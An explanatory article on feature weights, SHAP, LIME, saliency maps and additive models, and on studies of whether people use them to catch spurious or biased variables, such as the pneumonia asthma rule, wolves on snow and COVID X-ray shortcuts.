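# Do feature weights and other AI explanations help people detect spurious or biased variables?

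## What feature weights and attributions are, and what people hope to find in them

A predictive model uses inputs, called features or variables, to produce an output. A feature might be a person's income or age, a word in an email, or a pixel in an X-ray, and the output might be a credit score, a diagnosis or a price. Explanation tools report how much each feature contributed to the output, as a list of numbers, a bar chart or a heatmap. Some report feature weights, which are the numbers a simple model multiplies its features by. Anyone with access to the model can read these directly. Others report feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Software can compute attributions for any model, including those too complex for a person to follow.

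Much of the interest in feature weights and attributions comes from the hope that people who see which features a model uses will notice when it relies on the wrong ones. For example, the model may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data, or it may use addresses in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group. Experiments can test whether people notice such problems. Understanding the results requires knowing what the weights and attributions mean, and these numbers are easier to misread than they look in a bar chart.

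### A loan score, worked through

A linear model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Mx_M + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. The weight is the change in the output when that feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same.

Suppose a lender's score starts at zero, adds 4 points for every 10,000 of income, subtracts 6 for every 10,000 of debt, and subtracts 5 if the applicant lives in one of a set of flagged postcodes. One applicant earns 50,000, owes 10,000 and lives in a flagged postcode, so the score is 20 − 6 − 5 = 9. The average applicant earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, and a fifth of all applicants live in flagged postcodes, so the average score is 16 − 12 − 1 = 3. This applicant scores 6 points above average, and an attribution divides those 6 points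 among the features.

According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), when a linear model's features vary independently, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average value.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (10,000s) | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +4 |
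| Debt (10,000s) | −6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +6 |
| Postcode flag | −5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −4 |

Income has the highest weight, followed by postcode and then debt, but debt makes the highest contribution, followed by income and then postcode. Debt's weight is negative, but its contribution is positive because this applicant owes less than most. Both orderings are correct, because a weight is a slope that applies to everybody, while a contribution compares one person with the average.

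A weight also depends on the variable's units. If the lender recorded income in thousands, the income weight would shrink from 4 to 0.4 and look trivial beside the others, but every score would stay the same, and so would income's contribution of +4.

A critic of this lender would want to find the postcode row, but most applicants would not see a penalty there. An applicant outside the flagged area has a flag of 0 and a postcode contribution of −5 × (0 − 0.2) = +1. Four applicants in five would therefore see a small positive bar next to "postcode" and have little reason to object. The −4 in the table also understates what our applicant would gain from an address outside the flagged area, which is 5 points. If the pass mark were 10, the contributions would not show that this applicant fails with 9 but would pass with 14 at such an address.

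All this assumes that the features are independent. When they are correlated, as income and postcode usually are, even a linear model's weights can mislead a careful reader.

### Attributions for complex models

Neither a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, nor a neural network has a single weight for income. For such models, researchers use post hoc explanations, which they compute after training and which are separate from the model they describe.

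The method of Lundberg and Lee, which they named SHAP, extends the loan arithmetic to any model. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it serves to divide a joint payoff among players. Write $f_S(x)$ for the average prediction when one knows only the features in the set $S$, and $M$ for the number of features in the full set $F$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr]$$

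The formula starts from the average prediction and measures how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ is revealed, with the person's features revealed one at a time. This change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The order in which features are revealed affects how much credit each one gets. For example, a score might give 10 points only to people who have both a steady job and savings, with unknown features counted as absent. For someone who has both, if the job is revealed first, it adds nothing and the savings then add 10 points. If the savings are revealed first, the job adds all 10. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets 5 points.

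Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only this division has all three of these properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. The proof assumes a definition of what it means not to know a feature. In practice, software commonly takes a shortcut and fills in the unknown features as though they were independent of the known ones. It also has to sample subsets of features, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

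LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out to explain one prediction by fitting a simple model around it:

1. Break the case into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some components removed at random.
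3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear model to those outputs, with a cap on the number of components. Its weights are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the complex model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The explanation therefore holds near the case but may fail elsewhere. The choice of components also limits what LIME can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which cannot be explained by highlighting patches of the picture because no patch is responsible. LIME's output is also an estimate, because it works from a sample of copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*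 (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, which are hidden from a user who sees only the finished list of words.

Images have a cheaper option. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel:

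$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $I_0$ is the image. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. Simonyan and colleagues keep only the absolute size of each derivative, so their map does not distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

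The three methods give different answers for the loan score. The gradient gives 4, 6 and 5, the sizes of the weights. The Shapley values are +4, +6 and −4. Ignoring its cap on components, LIME returns the weights if it varies income and debt in their original units, and the contributions if it switches each feature between the applicant's value and the average. Each answer describes the same model correctly, so if "postcode" ranks second in one chart and last in another, the difference comes from the methods used to make the charts.

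### Who uses attributions now, and the errors they look for

The best recent evidence on how widely these methods are used comes from finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes SHAP and LIME as tools for explaining credit and insurance decisions. It cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which feature importance and SHAP were the methods UK firms used most. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, also finds that post hoc methods are the most widely used in credit scoring. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) names LIME as the common choice in lending and hiring but gives no figures.

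In the British regulators' next survey, 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Scores for inputs such as income and debt fit generative systems poorly, and the written explanations that language models produce are a separate topic.

European law adds to the demand for explanations. A mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her favour. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the case and the related rules, including a consumer credit directive that entitles borrowers to an explanation of automated credit assessments from 20 November 2026. The court suggested that a company might state how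 much a change in the person's data would have changed the result. For our loan applicant, that would be the 5-point difference from having another address, whereas a SHAP chart would show the −4.

Supervisors hope that explanations will help expose bias as well as inform customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report supervisors' concern that biases go undetected in models nobody can explain. They also cite an example of a good explanation from the international body of insurance supervisors, in which driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The explanation is clear, but a price can track ethnicity through a variable like location, and the 20% figure does not help the customer tell whether this price does.

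Users of such a list may be looking for any of three errors, and an attribution is not equally suited to them.

A spurious variable predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. They also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, which lack these headers, accuracy fell to 57.3%. This is the most favorable kind of case for an attribution. The held-out posts had the same spurious pattern, so testing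 on them did not reveal the problem, and a layperson can see that "Host" is irrelevant to religion.

A protected variable is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. A proxy variable is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. A proxy may predict well on new data and still be wrong to use, so accuracy tests will not expose it. Outcomes can also be unequal when the protected variable is left out of the model. In the preprint *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression, which is a linear model with its output converted to a probability, had no access to sensitive attributes. Its demographic parity ratio (the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged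 group) was still only 0.67. A neural network predicted defaults better and had a ratio of 0.58. An explanation of either model cannot list ethnicity, because ethnicity is not an input. The user would have to suspect that one of the listed features is a proxy for it.

The remaining error is a wrong prediction on one unusual case by a model whose variables are all reasonable. In our lender's score, an income of 300,000 contributes 4 × (30 − 4) = +104, enough to outweigh almost any debt. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes can go with volatile self-employment, which makes repayment less likely. The attribution would list income first, as one might expect of a loan model, so nothing in it would look out of place even though the prediction may be badly wrong.

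### Faithful to the model, right about the world

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. An attribution can be unfaithful, and even a faithful one does not show whether the model is right about the world.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by using logistic regressions and decision trees limited to at most ten features per case, so they knew which features each model used. LIME identified more than 90% of those features. With a black-box model, the correct answer isn't known, so if postcode is missing from a chart, the model may not use it or the explainer may have missed it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that the limits of these tools include a lack of agreed measures of correctness, explanations that are plausible but misleading, and explanations that change drastically after a small change in the data.

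Even a faithful explanation may give a refused applicant little reason to think the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a LIME output in which asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which the applicant finds absurd. They prove that if she is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some set of input values near hers, though not necessarily for hers. Most models are wrong somewhere, so this is a weak reason to overturn a decision. If her intuition is mistaken, its conflict with the LIME output supports no conclusion about the decision.

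They argue that other evidence works better: proof that the lender holds false data about her, facts that the model never took into account, or disagreement among equally good models. Disagreement can be measured by counting the models' decisions, without any feature attributions. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse her while 30 accept her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

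This result concerns an individual who wants a decision reversed. A developer deciding whether a model should be in use at all can treat "wrong somewhere nearby" as a reason to investigate. The newsgroup classifier is an example, although recognizing its flaw depended on a person already knowing that message headers have no bearing on religion, which the explanation did not show.

### What counts as success

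Claims that explanations "help people detect bias" combine several outcomes that experimenters measure separately. Users may say that something is wrong, for instance by pointing to the model's use of postcode. They may decline to trust or deploy the model. Or they may make better decisions themselves, as when a loan officer approves better loans with the explanation than without it.

One outcome does not guarantee the next. An officer can object to the postcode and still use the score because it is quick or management expects it. People who distrust every model will also reject the faulty ones, so an experiment has to include a sound model to show whether they detected the fault. Decisions are the hardest to improve, because the officer has to catch the model's errors without rejecting its good advice. The usual failure is overreliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is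 wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people without training in machine learning choose the better of two models. They recruited 100 online workers for each version of the task, showed them explanations from two newsgroup classifiers, the one that relied on headers and one trained on cleaned text, and asked which would do better in the real world. The classifier trained on cleaned text was less accurate on the original data (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen wrongly. Most workers chose correctly. However, choosing the better of two models is easier than deciding unprompted that the only model on offer is unfit.

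In another experiment, which used photographs, they asked participants both whether they trusted a deliberately bad classifier and how they thought it worked. This measured distrust separately from the ability to identify the fault. Their simulations used computer-generated "users" that were assumed to recognise every untrustworthy feature an explanation displayed, but it is uncertain whether real people would. None of these experiments had participants make their own decisions while seeing the model's advice.

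## A pneumonia model whose visible weights exposed a dangerous rule

A much-cited case of people catching a bad rule by reading a model comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The team still decided the networks were too dangerous to try on patients.

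The reason was a rule in another model, which consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. The rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, which doctors regard as a serious risk factor. It matched the data because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

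The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair that, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because they received extra care. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

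### One curve per variable

A single weight, as in logistic regression, works for a yes-or-no variable like asthma but badly for body temperature, where both very low and very high values are dangerous. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to pneumonia data from the project with a generalized additive model, or GAM, which replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

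Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$. To score a patient, the model adds the height of each curve at that patient's value to the baseline. The total is in log-odds, so a rise of 1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

About one patient in ten died, giving a baseline of −2.2 in log-odds. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. An 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other values contribute nothing, has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. For a patient under 50, age subtracts 0.27, and if nothing else contributes, the risk is 8%.

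The training software builds each curve by adding up many small decision trees, then shifts the curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A developer can therefore remove one curve without pushing everyone's predictions up or down. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to put error bars on the curves. They also included joint effects for ten pairs of variables and drew them as heatmaps.

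The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 variables. On held-out patients, the model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they suggest that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. Unlike a SHAP chart or a LIME list, the curves are the model itself, so a reader does not have to question whether they represent it faithfully.

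### What the curves showed

The asthma rule appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease as another example. The old rule-based model had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so people reading its rules could not have noticed those two patterns.

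Some other curves were odd for different reasons. Predicted risk was flat for heart rates between 40 and 120 because the data contained no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. Predicted risk also dropped after the age of 100, but there were few patients that old, and the error bars were wide enough to be consistent with no drop.

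A surprising curve isn't necessarily wrong, though. Risk jumped slightly at age 67, and the error bars there were fairly tight. The authors suggest that retirement might have changed people's insurance or their willingness to seek care, but they could not rule out overfitting or an unmeasured variable.

### What it took to notice

Detecting the rule required a model that people could read, a column for asthma in the data, and someone who knew that the rule made no medical sense. Caruana recalls that people didn't need a medical background to question it. At the next project meeting, the doctors said that the pattern was probably real and explained how treatment could have produced it. Without them, the team might have mistaken the rule for noise.

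To judge the asthma effect, the team also had to consider the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should leave the effect in, because asthmatic patients will go on receiving intensive care and surviving. The effect becomes an error only when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care. The asthma pattern therefore differs from the message headers in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which were no longer predictive in text from other sources. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern.

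A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, which predicted hospital readmission from 3,956 variables and had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they presented only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. Such a list would omit a term that wrongly lowered a patient's predicted risk.

### Editing the curve instead of deleting the variable

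In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), a set of lecture slides, Caruana argues against trying to fix the model by deleting the asthma column and retraining. He says this would stop developers from seeing the problem and make it harder to correct.

Removing the asthma column may not solve the problem, because other variables, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. In a model retrained without that column, the wheezing curve could drop to account for the asthmatic patients who survived, and patients who wheeze for other reasons would then look safer too. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated variable and retraining changes the curves in this way, although they give no figures for asthma.

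Caruana therefore advises keeping the variable during training, so that its own curve picks up the effect, and editing that curve afterwards. He recommends the same for race and gender. For asthma, the developer can set the curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other curves.

It is still unclear how high the redrawn asthma curve should go. Setting it to zero treats asthmatic patients as having average risk, but doctors think their risk is above average if they go untreated. The right value can't be estimated from the data, and withholding care to measure it would be unethical. Editing the asthma term also doesn't fix the terms for chest pain and lung disease, which need their own edits.

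Because the model has joint terms, different combinations of terms can give the same prediction, just as $10x$ equals $100x - 90x$. Someone could flatten a curve that looks bad and move its effect into a heatmap for a pair of variables without changing any prediction. Caruana calls this cheating. Anyone checking an edited model has to look at the heatmaps as well.

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues built a tool for such edits and used it with a physician on the same pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero. They also raised the risk curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. This edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly flagged two of them who had survived. A panel in the tool showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live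 longer.

In a model of sepsis in children, a physician on the team flattened a small dip in risk between 103 and 104°F, worried that a child could die because a temperature in that range kept the score too low. The physician also accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases. That tradeoff is reasonable for sepsis, but Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently because false alarms do more harm there.

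Experts don't always agree on what to edit, either. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the prediction for these applicants anyway, one of them because they thought having no debt should not count against an applicant. Another was unwilling to edit it without asking a finance expert. Some participants already edited models at work because lenders have to explain refusals to applicants, and a strange pattern is hard to defend on the phone. Editing for that reason can remove accurate patterns as well as wrong ones.

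### Planted faults that data scientists explained away

The method's developers found the errors in the pneumonia case, so we can't use it to estimate how often readers miss one. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, studied this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by planting faults.

Kaur and colleagues recruited 11 data scientists at a large technology company and gave each of them data from the 1994 US census, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a set of charts. Six participants worked with a GAM and its curves, and five with a boosted-tree model and SHAP plots. The researchers had collected six common problems from interviews with other data scientists. They built each problem into the task and asked a question related to it.

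| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners, so that predictions spiked at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of employment | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant variables | Education included twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
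| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, counting any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing as noticing a problem, and the questions about the data faults already named the variable concerned. An experienced data scientist could also spot the two problems that most people noticed without a chart. The 11 participants noticed the four faults in the data itself in only 11 of 44 possible cases, or a quarter, but on average they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

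Several participants noticed the oddity but dismissed it. One, working with the GAM, observed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and could not say why, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the age variable, found that it agreed with SHAP, and wrote "All's good!" The test and the SHAP plot used the same corrupted data, so their agreement did not show that the data was sound. Others trusted the software because it was public and popular.

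These faults were harder to recognise than the asthma rule. Few people have a firm idea of what 38-year-olds earn compared with 37-year-olds, and most participants did not know the dataset. The asthma rule contradicted common sense, and the pneumonia team had doctors they could ask. With only 11 participants, the exact counts in the table don't mean much, but they are low enough to show that being able to read a model does not make its faults obvious.

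Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. One participant looked at the scrambled SHAP charts and reasoned that a college-educated, married, white person in full-time private employment would have a high income, "which makes actual sense."

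In the survey, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so this advantage can't be attributed to the charts alone. People with more machine learning experience were less inclined to deploy the model. Still, for each type of chart, at most 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured.

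### Recent inspections and the cost of an edit

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022) describes a later model of this kind, a GAM whose curves clinicians reviewed with its developers. The team removed 18 curves, some because they contradicted medical knowledge or reflected quirks in the data, and others because they were too hard to interpret. The developers reported mixed results from involving clinicians.

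In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten physicians also rated SHAP summary plots, giving those for a heart disease model 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. The clinical team in *Supporting long-term condition management* discussed SHAP plots for a model of 12-month mortality and found the model plausible, with no obvious biases. Given Kaur and colleagues' results, neither finding is very reassuring. Ratings do not measure whether a reader would catch a fault, and failing to see a bias means little unless someone knows whether the model had one.

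Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) tested how editing a model affects its accuracy in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. They trained a GAM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. The model lowered its predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres below the surface, although physically such shallow groundwater should raise it. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground slid at two of them.

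The engineers redrew the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river, along with the joint terms for those variables. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, as the edit corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the new errors was for a site close to the river that had shaken hard but stayed in place. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model had predicted this site correctly for the wrong physical reason, and that soil type, which was not in the data, may explain why the ground there did not move.

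In the pneumonia case, a good edit could lower test accuracy because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same special care. Nobody had treated the ground in Christchurch, so this does not explain the accuracy lost there. The engineers may have removed patterns specific to one dataset, or their physical expectations may have been incomplete, and only data from another earthquake could show which. They did not edit the elevation curve, even though elevation was highly influential in the model, because they had no clear physical expectation of its shape.

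## Image models caught using snow, copyright tags and hospital markings

The pneumonia team could see the asthma rule because their data had a column for asthma. An image model's features are pixels, which mean little one at a time, so no single feature represents snow or a caption in the corner. To find out whether the model relies on the background, a developer needs a saliency map or a method like LIME, and then has to interpret the highlighted regions. Researchers have used these methods to expose some well-known errors, including one they had built into a model themselves.

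### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a logistic regression to image features from a pretrained Google network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

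The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

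| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is good evidence that the explanations helped students identify the cue. Nearly half had already thought of snow, probably because the two mistakes pointed to it, but they had also suggested other patterns.

The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their minds because they looked at the mistakes again or wondered why the researchers were repeating the question. The students also never judged a reliable classifier, so they may have become warier of models in general. After the explanations, three students trusted the classifier but only two failed to name snow, so at least one student named snow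 and still trusted the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

The error was also easy to find because a single cue, snow, accounted for the predictions. Snow filled a large part of the picture, and everyone can name it and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

### A tag in the corner of horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe an error that nobody had planted. They examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local edges and textures as a long list of statistics, and fed these to a linear model. For comparison, they trained a deep neural network to recognise the same kinds of object.

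They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score and works backwards, dividing the score among the units in each layer:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the part of the score assigned to unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If unit $j$ has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output, unlike the derivatives in a gradient map.

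On some horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag crediting the source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

The test scores showed little sign of a problem. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of an object above other pictures, was 80% on horses for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the deep network. The Fisher vector classifier was at least 13 points behind on cats, cows, dogs and sheep, so its near tie on horses looks suspicious in hindsight. However, the two models also scored similarly on chairs and sofas, and nobody could have deduced from these scores that the classifier was using a copyright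 tag.

To confirm the error, the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". The heatmap had highlighted the tag, but heatmaps can misrepresent what a model relies on. The edits showed that the tag did change the prediction.

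Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use gaps in the algorithm's output to judge whether the groups are clearly distinct, and show the groups to a person.

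For the horse photographs, this produced four groups. The heatmaps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups highlighted the copyright tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A highlighted corner is much less likely to be a fluke when it appears across a whole group of heatmaps than when it appears in only one.

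The researchers already knew about the tag, but the clustering also revealed an error they had not known about in the deep network that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this error.

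### X-rays that gave away their source

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the networks were recognising where an X-ray came from. The groups had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

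To test this, they assembled a similar dataset of 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. They built a second dataset from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, in which the X-rays of COVID-19 patients and those of other patients came from more similar places. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

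DeGrave and colleagues reported that the networks reached an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. The networks therefore lost roughly half their advantage over random guessing (0.5). The drop was no smaller for simpler models. It also remained when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so patients who tested positive but had normal-looking lungs don't fully explain it.

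The drop showed that the networks were using something other than disease, but it didn't show what. Saliency maps suggested several candidates. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

Here too, the researchers checked the heatmaps by editing images. In one example, they swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the predicted log-odds of the disease rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. For the patient with COVID-19, the log-odds fell from 10 to 4.4, which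 still means a probability of about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the predicted risk, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

To get a broader view of how the sources differed, the researchers also trained a generative network to alter X-rays from one group until they resembled those from the other. The network changed the side markers and image borders, but also how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a sign of disease. The data therefore contained real evidence of COVID-19 alongside the shortcuts.

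The earlier paper *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem without relying on heatmaps for the comparison. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data.

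Testing on outside data can miss errors too, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, if COVID-19 is more common in the same sex in both the training data and the outside data, a network that infers a patient's sex from the X-ray will do better than chance on both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both the patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, even in images from new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, even though the models did better than chance on outside data.

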